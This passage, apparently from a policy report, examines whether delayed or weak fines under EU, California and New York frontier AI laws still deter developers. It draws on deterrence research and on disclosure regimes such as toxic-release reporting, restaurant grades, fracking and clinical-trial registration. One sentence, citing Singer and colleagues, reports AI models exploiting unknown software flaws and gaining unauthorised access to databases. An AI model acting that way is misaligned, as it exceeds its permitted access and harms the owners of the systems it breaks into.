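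The difference could be large. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Three per cent of that is about $1 billion, compared with about $77 million a year earlier. In the worked example, turnover growth of about 29% a year would be enough to cancel out both the discount and the risk of repeal.

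That assumes the actual fine rises with the maximum, which it may not. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and to keep the fine proportionate. A missing summary does not become more serious because the company that omitted it has grown. For smaller providers, even the maximum does not rise while the fixed limit of €15 million applies. And a company growing thirteenfold in a year can probably earn more than 15% by investing in itself, so its own discount rate may be much higher.

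### What the research on punishment shows

In the simplified formula, doubling the probability of a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine, but people do not seem to respond that way. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment, citing five studies he finds convincing.

Three of the five found no deterrent effect:

- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun cases against people with felony records to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Comparisons with juvenile arrests in Richmond and with gun homicides in similar cities showed no apparent effect.
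- In Florida, offenders face adult courts from the age of 18. Individual crime histories showed only a tiny drop in offending at that birthday, nowhere near statistical significance.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult responsibility thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to be jailed for stealing a car. There was no convincing evidence that they reported committing fewer crimes.

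A fourth study looked at California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony can bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. The law did have a deterrent effect, but it took an extreme penalty to produce it.

The fifth study is the closest to the problem of delayed fines. It was a randomised trial of ways to get people to pay overdue court-ordered fines, and it found that the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes that punishment does not have to be harsh, but that the certain consequence has to be unpleasant. Losing eight minutes' revenue may not be unpleasant enough, even if the loss is certain.

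Nagin also infers from these studies that each additional unit of punishment deters less than the one before. If companies respond similarly, Europe's move from no possible fine to a large one in August 2026 should matter more than raising the maximum later. California's decision to cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million may also have weakened deterrence more than a similar cut to a much larger fine would have. But the studies measured years in prison, and nobody has established that fines on companies follow the same pattern.

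Researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less than its certainty or severity, partly because speed is hard to measure. The theory is also ambiguous for prison, since some people would rather get a sentence over with. It is clear for fines, because, as Nagin notes, paying later is always better for the person who pays. A survey of 252 University of Arizona students about drinking and driving, published in 2001, found that the certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending but its swiftness did not. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, nevertheless ranks speed as less important than certainty but more important than severity.

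The evidence on speed is limited and mixed, and it may not apply to AI developers. A student deciding whether to drive home drunk is a poor model for a legal department that knows the enforcement date. A company can explicitly calculate the effect of a delayed fine, and it can't go to prison, so if anything the fine should matter more to it than to the students.

The people who make a decision may also not bear the penalty for it. Suppose a manager skips a safety test in 2025 to meet a launch date, and the company is fined in 2028. By then the manager may have collected a bonus and left, so the manager's expected penalty is close to zero, whatever the company's discount rate. A company can correct this with internal discipline. In the interviews reported in *There Is No Quick Fix*, all 18 compliance officers who discussed sanctions wanted the option of punishing employees, but none thought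 it a suitable first step.

Research on companies is harder to find. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affected corporate offending. Ten studies compared punishment and offending across companies at a single point in time. Their average correlation was 0.083 in the direction of deterrence (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so there could be no deterrent effect or a modest one.

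CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department assessment based on that review, rates these strategies "Ineffective". The results don't support a rating that strong, because most of the studies had weak designs and regulators tend to punish the companies that break the most rules, which can hide a deterrent effect. But in the few categories where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, the less rigorous studies found stronger effects, so better research might well lower the estimated effect further.

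*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only type of intervention that reduced offending by companies when regulators used it alone. That result varied with how the studies measured it. Combinations of interventions had a more consistent effect. In the 2014 review, the average correlation for combinations across six company-level studies was 0.114, which is small but statistically significant. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay on the 2016 findings, argues that more frequent inspections are especially important because they raise the chance of detection.

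If deterrence comes mostly from inspections, Europe's year-long enforcement gap weakened it by more than the delay in fines alone, because the AI Office also lacked its investigative powers that year and was less likely to detect violations. California has had the power to sue from the start, but it dropped the audits that would have come closest to an inspection.

These studies cover pollution, price-fixing and workplace accidents, among other things, and failing to publish a document is a minor offence by comparison. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) gives failure to submit a report to a regulator as an example of a "technical" violation. A company may commit such a breach through carelessness rather than calculation, in which case the first premise fails. A company that has not thought about the fine will not respond to an earlier one either,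 so reminders and guidance would probably be more effective. The premise also fails for some companies that obey the law as a matter of policy and never work out whether a breach would be profitable.

### Why a calculating company might comply early

Even a company that cares only about money may obey a rule before anyone can enforce it, because it expects enforcement later. This is called *anticipatory compliance*, and companies do it for three main reasons.

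A company can't leave all of its compliance work to the week before a regulator gains its powers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says developers will have to write public notices and set up procedures for responding to incidents. They may also need to hire people, agree on testing methods and decide who can stop a release.

But this explains only why a company would start preparing before enforcement begins, not why it would comply before then. If preparations take nine months and the enforcement gap lasts a year, a company that wants to spend as little as possible will start three months into the gap and finish on the day enforcement begins, so it will be in breach for the whole year.

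Lead time alone does not make a company comply before enforcement begins. It may comply early because it is unsure how long the work will take and allows a margin for safety, or because the duty depends on something it can't recreate later. A developer that keeps no record of where its training data came from may be unable to reconstruct one a year afterwards, so it has to start before training, whatever the enforcement date. A summary that an employee can write from existing records in a fortnight gives the developer no such reason to start early.

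The company also has to believe that enforcement will start on time. When the Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk rules, businesses that had prepared early had already paid for work they did not yet need, so some of them may wait next time.

A second reason is that breaches can accumulate. If a court treated each day without a framework as a separate violation of SB 53, a year without one could cost a developer up to $365 million. If it counted one violation for each missing document, the total might be $1 million. Steptoe gives three examples of violations: failing to publish or update a framework, failing to make the required disclosures and failing to report incidents. A developer that did all three would face several penalties, but far fewer than 365.

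New York's RAISE Act gives some support to the lower count. It sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing registration, which suggests that the legislature specified daily penalties where it wanted them. In Europe, a longer breach can justify a larger fine, but only up to the maximum, and it is unsettled whether the Commission can count the months before August 2026.

An accumulating fine also deters delay only if each further day of the breach increases it. If a company already expects the maximum, the fine gives it no further reason to publish this month instead of next. If it expects the regulator to disregard the first year, the fine gives it no reason to publish until that year is nearly over. Deterrence through accumulation therefore requires a rule that bases the fine on how long the breach lasts, a regulator that can penalize the earlier period, and a maximum that the company has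 not yet reached.

The third reason is that a developer releasing several models a year will deal with the same regulator repeatedly. The AI Office can choose which company to investigate first, how many documents to request and whether to accept a promise in place of a fine. A company that ignored the law during the gap before penalties apply could face closer scrutiny for years.

Closer scrutiny could outweigh the gain in the worked example. At a 15% discount rate, paying an extra $30 million a year indefinitely is equivalent to losing $200 million today. If the law also has a 20% chance of disappearing every two years, the extra cost would have to be about $57 million a year to equal the same loss. Closer scrutiny could plausibly cost a large developer that much if it delayed a major release, but probably not if it only meant more paperwork.

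For this to work, the regulator has to notice the breach, remember it and have enough discretion to treat the company differently. The company has to expect to be selling models in the same market years from now and believe that the regulator will eventually punish someone. Schell-Busey and colleagues liken the combination of methods they recommend to *responsive regulation*, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves on to penalties if a company keeps resisting. Persuasion is more effective when the company knows that penalties will follow, and until August 2026 the AI Office could point only to powers it did not yet have.

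California's arrangements suit this kind of relationship less well. The attorney general's office also enforces the state's other laws, so a developer may rarely deal with it. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, so it should know the developers best, but it cannot fine them. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will be closer to a specialist regulator, but the main penalties there also depend on the attorney general's willingness to sue.

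## How publication can change conduct without a fine

In 2010, American states began to require oil and gas companies to publish the chemicals they pumped into certain wells, and a number of states adopted such rules from then on. The rules put no limit on pollution, yet samples showed that river water in areas with such wells became measurably cleaner. This gives a reason to doubt the sceptic's third premise, that a breach hurts a company only if it brings a penalty.

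Other disclosure rules have had no effect, or an effect that researchers could not find when they looked again. Whether a rule works seems to depend mostly on who reads the disclosure and what they can do about it.

### From publication to changed conduct

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe how disclosure changes conduct through an "action cycle". A law makes a company publish new information. The people who might use it, such as customers, investors or neighbours, have to understand it and act on it. The company then has to notice their reaction, work out what caused it and change what it does. They consider a rule effective only if that change serves the law's purpose.

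A break at any link stops the process, and their examples include a break at every one:

- Some US states required hospitals to disclose medical errors, but few people see an error happen, and it can take an expert to tell one from an unavoidable complication. Much of the information never existed in a form that a hospital could publish.
- Employers had to post safety sheets about hazardous chemicals. Workers understood only about 60% of the contents.
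- Large employers had to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant. The notice was clear enough, but it did nothing to create other jobs.
- A candidate for office who loses votes may have no way of telling whether voters disliked a donor that the campaign disclosed.
- A carmaker that loses sales over a poor rollover rating may need three or four years to design a safer car.

Companies can respond quickly to disclosure but improve the wrong thing. Journalists ranked factories by the pounds of toxic chemicals they released, which encouraged managers to reduce total pounds rather than the risk to people nearby.

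Publishing safety frameworks can change developers' conduct if customers use them to choose between models. A bank might be comparing two AI models, where one developer's framework promises outside testing before each release and the other's says that the company weighs all relevant factors. The bank's staff have to be able to tell from this which model is safer, and the bank has to accept that the safer model may be more expensive or less capable. The developer that loses the contract then has to find out why. Companies also have to publish the frameworks in the first place. Under some rules with weak or missing penalties, companies have not filed, so even the pressure of publicity can depend on the threat of a fine.

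Companies often act before anyone has read their disclosures. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. This is anticipatory compliance, but the managers were trying to predict the reactions of customers, investors and reporters rather than a regulator. Publicity can therefore change conduct sooner than a fine, sometimes before the duty to disclose begins. But managers have to expect that somebody will mind, and they would stop expecting it if nobody noticed the first round of disclosures.

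### When silence gives a company away

A company might disclose without any law, because customers would assume its silence hid something unfavorable. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Suppose five developers sell similar models. If customers knew how safe each model was, they would pay $100 a month for the safest and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others. If no developer publishes safety information, customers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, $60. The two safest developers can charge more by proving how safe their models are, so they publish. Customers then know that any silent developer is among the bottom three, and they offer $40, the average of those. The $60 developer can charge more than that by publishing, so it publishes too. The remaining two models are worth $30 on average, so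 the $40 developer publishes, and everyone can infer that the last silent developer has the least safe model.

Now suppose that publishing costs each developer $15 a month per customer in staff time and legal risk. The top three still publish. The $40 developer would gain only $10 from publishing, so it doesn't, and customers can't distinguish it from the worst developer. An adherence duty can raise the cost of publishing by adding to the legal risk.

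The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap and the company knows how good its own product is. Customers must also notice when a company discloses nothing, be able to trust what it does publish, agree on what counts as better, and be willing to pay for it.

AI safety information often fails to meet these conditions. A developer may not know how dangerous its model is, since testing methods are still immature. Two companies may test for different dangers in different ways, so customers can't easily compare the results, and few customers could repeat the tests. Most seriously, a customer bears very little of the risk that frontier AI laws are meant to address. If a stranger uses a model to help make a biological weapon, a firm that bought the same model to write software loses hardly more than anyone else. The five models in the example would therefore sell for nearly the same price, and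 no developer would gain by publishing. Unravelling is more plausible for dangers that fall on the buyer, such as a model leaking the buyer's data.

When disclosure is voluntary, not every business will always disclose, even in the restaurant trade, where the danger falls on the customer. *Incomplete Disclosure* examines a scheme that let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grade. The better A-grade restaurants tended not to post theirs, apparently because they felt no need to prove themselves, while weaker As and stronger Bs posted their grades to stand out.

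Under a legal duty to publish, companies can no longer choose to stay silent. The duty does not give customers a common scale for comparing companies or a reason to pay for safety, so it helps most where companies with good safety practices were staying quiet because of cost or habit. It can also discourage testing if companies must publish test results but do not have to run tests.

### What happened under four disclosure rules

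Supporters of disclosure often start with the US Toxics Release Inventory. In 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, had killed more than 2,000 people, Congress required manufacturers to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory released. Most of these releases were legal. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, recount that neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest, because providing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999.

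Disclosure explains at most part of that decline. Releases into the air fell by 61%, but the Clean Air Act of 1990 had introduced new controls on toxic emissions. Three paper and pulp plants accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was low, and one had installed equipment under a settlement with the EPA. Bui, who studied oil refineries, concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but did not cause it alone. Excluding chemicals that other laws regulate doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, as *What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior from the TRI* points out, because those laws also change a plant's materials and processes, and so its releases of other chemicals.

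Some of the decline may also reflect inaccurate reporting rather than lower emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many real datasets, far more figures begin with 1 than with 9, but numbers that people have guessed or invented often lack this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid lacked it. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures became more accurate over time.

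Restaurant hygiene grades avoid the problem of self-reporting, because a government inspector sets the grade. Los Angeles County introduced A, B and C cards for restaurant windows in January 1998. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, from 1995 to 1999. Their study became the standard example of disclosure that works, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grades.

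Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the illness finding with much more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California just before grading began. Investigators traced it mainly to a single egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region, including in places that had not changed their restaurant policies. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, the salmonella rate dropped by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles.

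Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" of the same size. The original model had also assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect was about zero.

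Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the restaurant grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That spillover would be strange, since the salmonella rate fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles County, which had the grades. Ho and colleagues tested for spillovers and found no significant ones.

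The re-analysis did not address Jin and Leslie's other findings, that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Later evidence from San Francisco supports the finding about customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive another. Publishing inspection results can therefore change how customers and restaurants behave, although nobody has shown convincingly that it reduced hospitalizations in Los Angeles.

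Mine-safety records isolate the effect of publicity better, because a federal agency had already long listed inspections, violations and accidents on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat much of this information in their financial filings. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the quarterly and annual reports had to include deaths, flagrant violations and pending legal actions.

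*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares these companies' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11% more at the SEC-registered companies' mines. Injuries fell by 11% in one version of the study and by 13% in the draft that Woody describes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Productivity also seems to have fallen, which suggests the companies were spending time on safety and not merely improving their records.

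Listed companies may have become more careful anyway after April 2010, when an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a listed company. But investors did react to the disclosures themselves. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, an earlier version of the research, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues to get miners out of a dangerous area.

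The evidence on fracking, the injection of fluid into rock to release oil and gas, is the most detailed of the four. Companies had to disclose the chemicals in the fluid, the operator and the exact location of each well, usually within 30 to 120 days. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) uses 325,351 measurements of salts in surface water from 16 states between 2006 and 2019, so it does not rely on company reports. These salts come up with the wastewater from fracked wells, which makes them a good sign of a leak or spill. Because the states adopted their rules at different times, the study could compare river basins with and without fracking before and after each rule took effect.

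Concentrations of four salts fell by 9% to 14%, although the drop in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Concentrations normally rise three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces the most wastewater, and this spike shrank by 22%. Areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover, showed no similar change. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but over 90% of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

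Companies handled their wastewater better after the rules took effect, even though the forms did not ask about it. Bonetti and colleagues attribute this to public pressure. Over the same period, local newspapers ran more stories about fracking's effect on water, campaign groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that already had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and in states that required faster filing.

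Companies may have spent significant sums in response. The International Energy Agency's recommended measures to prevent leaks and treat wastewater would add roughly $2.4 million to a well that costs between $4 million and $12 million. But the harm was modest to begin with. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon's *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* found that new wells raised salt levels only slightly, and that the levels stayed well below toxic limits. The fracking result also deserves some caution, because the restaurant finding looked solid for about 15 years before anyone re-examined it.

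### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure usually fails, and Ho and colleagues quote their description of it as a "spectacular failure". They argue that it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and readers have to find it, understand it and use it well. Most people don't want to study a complicated decision, even an important one. Making a disclosure short enough to read means leaving out information that matters, and people have to divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive.

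Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators keep passing disclosure rules because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. Such a rule does harm if it takes the place of one that would have protected someone. They once accepted restaurant grades as an effective example of simplification, but a re-analysis of the grades has since weakened the case for that exception.

Supporters of disclosure concede much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosures meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage. Few people who lived near a fracked well probably read the list of chemicals and their registry numbers, but reporters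 and campaigners could read it for them, and the companies knew that. A disclosure can change a company's conduct even if only a few dozen experts read it, as long as they can make trouble for the company.

AI safety frameworks also have expert readers, so the complaint that disclosure overloads consumers mostly doesn't apply to them. The complaint that disclosure displaces better rules is harder to dismiss, since California and New York both dropped a substantive duty. But after SB 1047 was vetoed, California's realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. The Illinois audit is also some evidence that a disclosure law doesn't have to end the debate over better rules.

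### Who could act on an AI disclosure, and how soon

Hardly any research measures how people react to AI developers' disclosures, so the speeds below are rough estimates based on how each group normally makes decisions.

| Audience | What it could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Object, refuse to take part, report a breach, resign | Days |
| Investors | Sell shares or decline to fund the company | Minutes for listed shares, months for a private company |
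| Rival developers | Copy a practice or undercut it | Weeks to months |
| Customers | Switch models or demand contract terms | Days for an individual, up to a contract's length for a business |
| Insurers | Raise a premium or exclude a risk | Usually at the annual renewal |
| Courts | Award damages or order a company to stop | Usually years, sometimes weeks for an urgent order |
| Legislators | Turn a published practice into a legal duty | A year or more |

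Staff are the only audience that can routinely compare the published framework with what the company does. They would know if the company skipped a test the framework promises, and they could cite the text in a meeting. Fung and colleagues note that safety and environmental managers can use a disclosure requirement to win support for improvements they had already proposed without success. But employees may depend on the company for their pay and shares, and SB 53 protects only some of them as whistleblowers.

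Investors are the quickest to react to disclosures if a company's shares trade publicly. If a developer worth $300 billion lost 0.39% of its value, as mine owners did on average after an imminent danger order, its shareholders would lose about $1.2 billion. That is over a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. However, this comparison overstates the likely effect of AI disclosures, because an imminent danger order reports a specific hazard that an inspector found and that can interrupt production, while a safety framework describes a company's own plans. Share prices also fell when the first toxic release figures appeared, but there is little evidence that investors kept reacting in later years.

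Now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, securities law gives it another reason to be careful about what it says. Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement about safety might sue, whether or not California's attorney general does.

An insurer can ask for test results before it agrees to cover a developer, so it may be better informed than customers who rely on published documents. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. An insurer may respond by refusing to cover the risk at all, which would put pressure only on developers that need the cover.

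Business customers are a more promising source of pressure than individuals. A large buyer can ask the developer to explain its framework, or write part of it into a contract. The developer then learns exactly what the buyer wants, which fixes one of the weakest steps between disclosure and changed conduct. But the buyer's main concerns will probably be reliability and data security, which a developer could satisfy without reducing catastrophic risk. Individuals can cancel a subscription in a minute, but the Yelp study suggests that they respond to warnings they see while making a choice, and a framework posted on a developer's website is not that kind of warning.

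AI developers will certainly read each other's frameworks, but what they learn may not improve safety. Bonetti and colleagues cite research suggesting that American companies cut greenhouse gas emissions partly by comparing themselves with other firms' disclosures. Fracking companies, however, seem to have used their industry's disclosures to copy the fluid mixes of more productive wells, and those mixes were not necessarily cleaner. An AI developer could likewise copy either a good test or the vaguest sentence from a rival's framework.

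Private lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the harm. A developer's published framework could help someone who has been harmed show that the developer knew about a danger and failed to take a precaution it had described. Causation would still be difficult to prove. Fracking companies had to publish the chemicals they used, but wastewater from several operators can reach the same river, and courts often dismissed contamination claims. Someone harmed in a cyberattack would face a similar problem if the attacker could have used any of several models. Like a duty to follow the framework, the prospect of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to promise less.

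### Disclosure as evidence for the next law

Legislators are the slowest audience, but only they can bind every developer at once. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, base much of their case for SB 53 on the role of legislators. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench the wrong policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what everyone has learned to write better rules.

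If this is right, the success of SB 53 over a year would depend on whether officials knew more at the end of the year than at the beginning, and a lack of fines would not show that the law had failed.

The Toxics Release Inventory is an encouraging precedent. Congress had no reliable national picture of toxic pollution until companies had to report it. Fung and colleagues found that home buyers and job seekers largely ignored the figures, but federal regulators and legislators quickly began using them. They also found that the stricter rules that followed gave companies another reason to cut their releases.

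However, the new air pollution controls of 1990 came four years after the disclosure law of 1986. A developer that released a model every 73 days, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would release about 20 in that time. The serious objection to "trust but verify" is therefore that harm may occur before anyone has learned enough from disclosure to prevent it. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

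How much this objection matters depends on the kind of harm. If small incidents come first and resemble the large ones, each report gives legislators a warning they can use. Software intrusions may well follow that pattern. If the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe, legislators who waited for evidence will have waited too long. Singer and colleagues do not treat disclosure as sufficient. They say SB 53 should not be the last word, and that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

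SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident makes it harder for legislators to learn from near misses. A theft of model weights that hurts nobody falls outside the definition, so the state could miss the early warning that the case for disclosure relies on. Legislators may also learn little from the anonymous annual digest. Disclosure can resolve the evidence dilemma only if legislators hear about near misses in enough detail to act.

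### What the successful rules had in common

In the clearest successes, people outside the company produced the information or could check it. Inspectors wrote the citations against mines and scored the restaurants in San Francisco. Fracking companies filled in their own forms, but anyone could test the rivers. The Toxics Release Inventory relied on factories' own estimates, and its results are the hardest to trust. AI developers write their own frameworks and reports on new models. Illinois will require an independent audit from 2028. Outside researchers can test some of a model's behaviour once it is on sale, but can't see how the company decided to release it.

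The successful disclosures also identified a specific well, mine or restaurant, so readers knew whom to blame and could compare one with another. SB 53's ten topics let readers compare frameworks under the same headings, but they don't provide common measurements. Two developers can both describe a "threshold" for dangerous capabilities and mean different things by it.

The disclosures under each rule also had readers with the skill and motive to use them. Toxic release data began to put more pressure on companies in 1998, when the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let people look up polluters by zip code and cost about $450,000 to set up. According to Graham and Miller, the president of the chemical industry's trade association warned its members almost immediately that they would have to make further cuts. AI disclosures meet this condition fairly well,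 since journalists, researchers and campaign groups already follow the leading developers. It is much less certain that disclosures from smaller developers, which few people watch, would find such readers.

Finally, the companies could respond without giving up their main business. A fracking company could manage its wastewater better and still drill the well. An AI developer can likewise publish a missing document, run another test or strengthen its security. Delaying a major model, however, would interfere with its main business, and none of the four cases shows publicity alone persuading companies to stop selling a profitable product.

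The third premise is therefore false for breaches that outsiders can see. A developer that fails to publish a framework, or openly breaks a clear promise in one, can lose the trust of staff, investors and customers long before a court rules. The premise is close to true when a company quietly skips a risk assessment, unless an employee speaks up. Incident reports are the AI disclosures most like a mine-safety citation, because they describe a particular event at a particular company. But California keeps them confidential, so investors and customers cannot react to them, and the response is left to the state.

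## What happened elsewhere when penalties were missing, late or raised

Since 2007, US law has required the organisations behind many clinical trials to make their results public. The regulator can fine an offender more than $10,000 a day for each trial, but in nearly two decades it has not fined anyone. Cases like this help separate the effect of a legal duty to publish from the effect of an expected penalty.

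There is evidence that publicity can reduce river pollution and make mines safer, but it applies only when companies publish. This section examines how many do so when little happens to those that don't. The rules on clinical trials, modern slavery statements and hiring software have existed for years with hardly any enforcement. The maximum fine for American hospitals that hide their prices rose sharply after a year. The EU's data protection law gave companies two years to prepare, and its largest cases then took years more.

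### Clinical trials: a large fine that nobody has paid

Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, a trial's sponsor (the company, university or public body responsible for it) has to post results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of this by defining the covered trials through fields in the registry. It also confirmed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. The first trials under the rule had to report in January 2018.

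DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, wrote software that applied the rule's definition to every trial on the registry. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, leaving 2,487 trials in breach. Including late reports, 63.8% of the trials due had posted results. Strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines, but DeVito and colleagues found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the rule.

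Two in five is a rough estimate of compliance with a clear duty when no penalty follows. Some of those sponsors would have published anyway, so the duty itself achieved less than that. Compliance probably rose less than threefold after the law was clarified, still without a single fine. A 2015 study had found only 13.4% of trials reporting within a year, but it had to guess which trials the law covered and included some that it didn't.

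The share of trials reported on time levelled off from July 2018 but did not collapse as sponsors saw that the FDA was fining nobody. This is some evidence that fear of a fine was not the main reason compliant sponsors reported on time. However, the data cover less than two years, and sponsors may have needed longer to lose that fear.

After adjusting for other differences, sponsors with the most trials on the registry had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. These gaps look more like differences in staff and routines than calculations about fines. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which looks more like a choice.

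The FDA has had more success with letters. Before taking formal action, it sends a sponsor a "pre-notice" that a particular trial seems to be in breach. In *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) examined 58 of these letters, sent between 2013 and April 2021. Sponsors who got one took a median of three weeks to post their results, according to CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says*.

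A sponsor that has ignored a general duty for a year or more will often comply within a month once the regulator writes to it about a specific trial. The FDA chose whom to write to, so other sponsors might respond more slowly, and each letter carried the threat of a fine. But sponsors had faced that threat all along, and the new element was that the FDA had noticed the breach. This fits the finding that certainty deters better than severity. However, the FDA sent only 58 letters. Even if all of them had concerned the 2,487 trials in breach, they would have reached about one in 43.

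Formal notices came much later. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the first recipient, Acceleron Pharma, which finished a trial in June 2017 and so should have reported results by about June 2018. Acceleron ignored a pre-notice the FDA sent in July 2020, and the agency sent a formal notice in April 2021, nearly three years after the deadline. Public Citizen noted that by July 2023 the FDA had sent five formal notices and four of the recipients had dealt with the problem. In the summer of 2026, the table of notices in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* listed eight recipients, and its column for fine amounts was empty.

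In February 2023 the group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to start imposing fines. A year later, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices in 13 years, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*.

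On March 30, 2026, the FDA then sent a mass email to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) gives an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. TranspariMED, a campaign group that had suggested the mass email, attributes the gap to how Congress wrote the law, because FDA staff have to go through a trial's file to be sure that it is covered. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

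Either estimate is better than the 36% of due trials that had no results in 2019, so reporting seems to have improved without fines. Part of that improvement is because sponsors have had years to post old results late. The newer figures don't show how many sponsors now meet the one-year deadline.

### Modern slavery statements: publication with almost no sanction

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 comes close to being a publication duty without a penalty. Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement describing the steps they have taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains, or saying that they have taken none.

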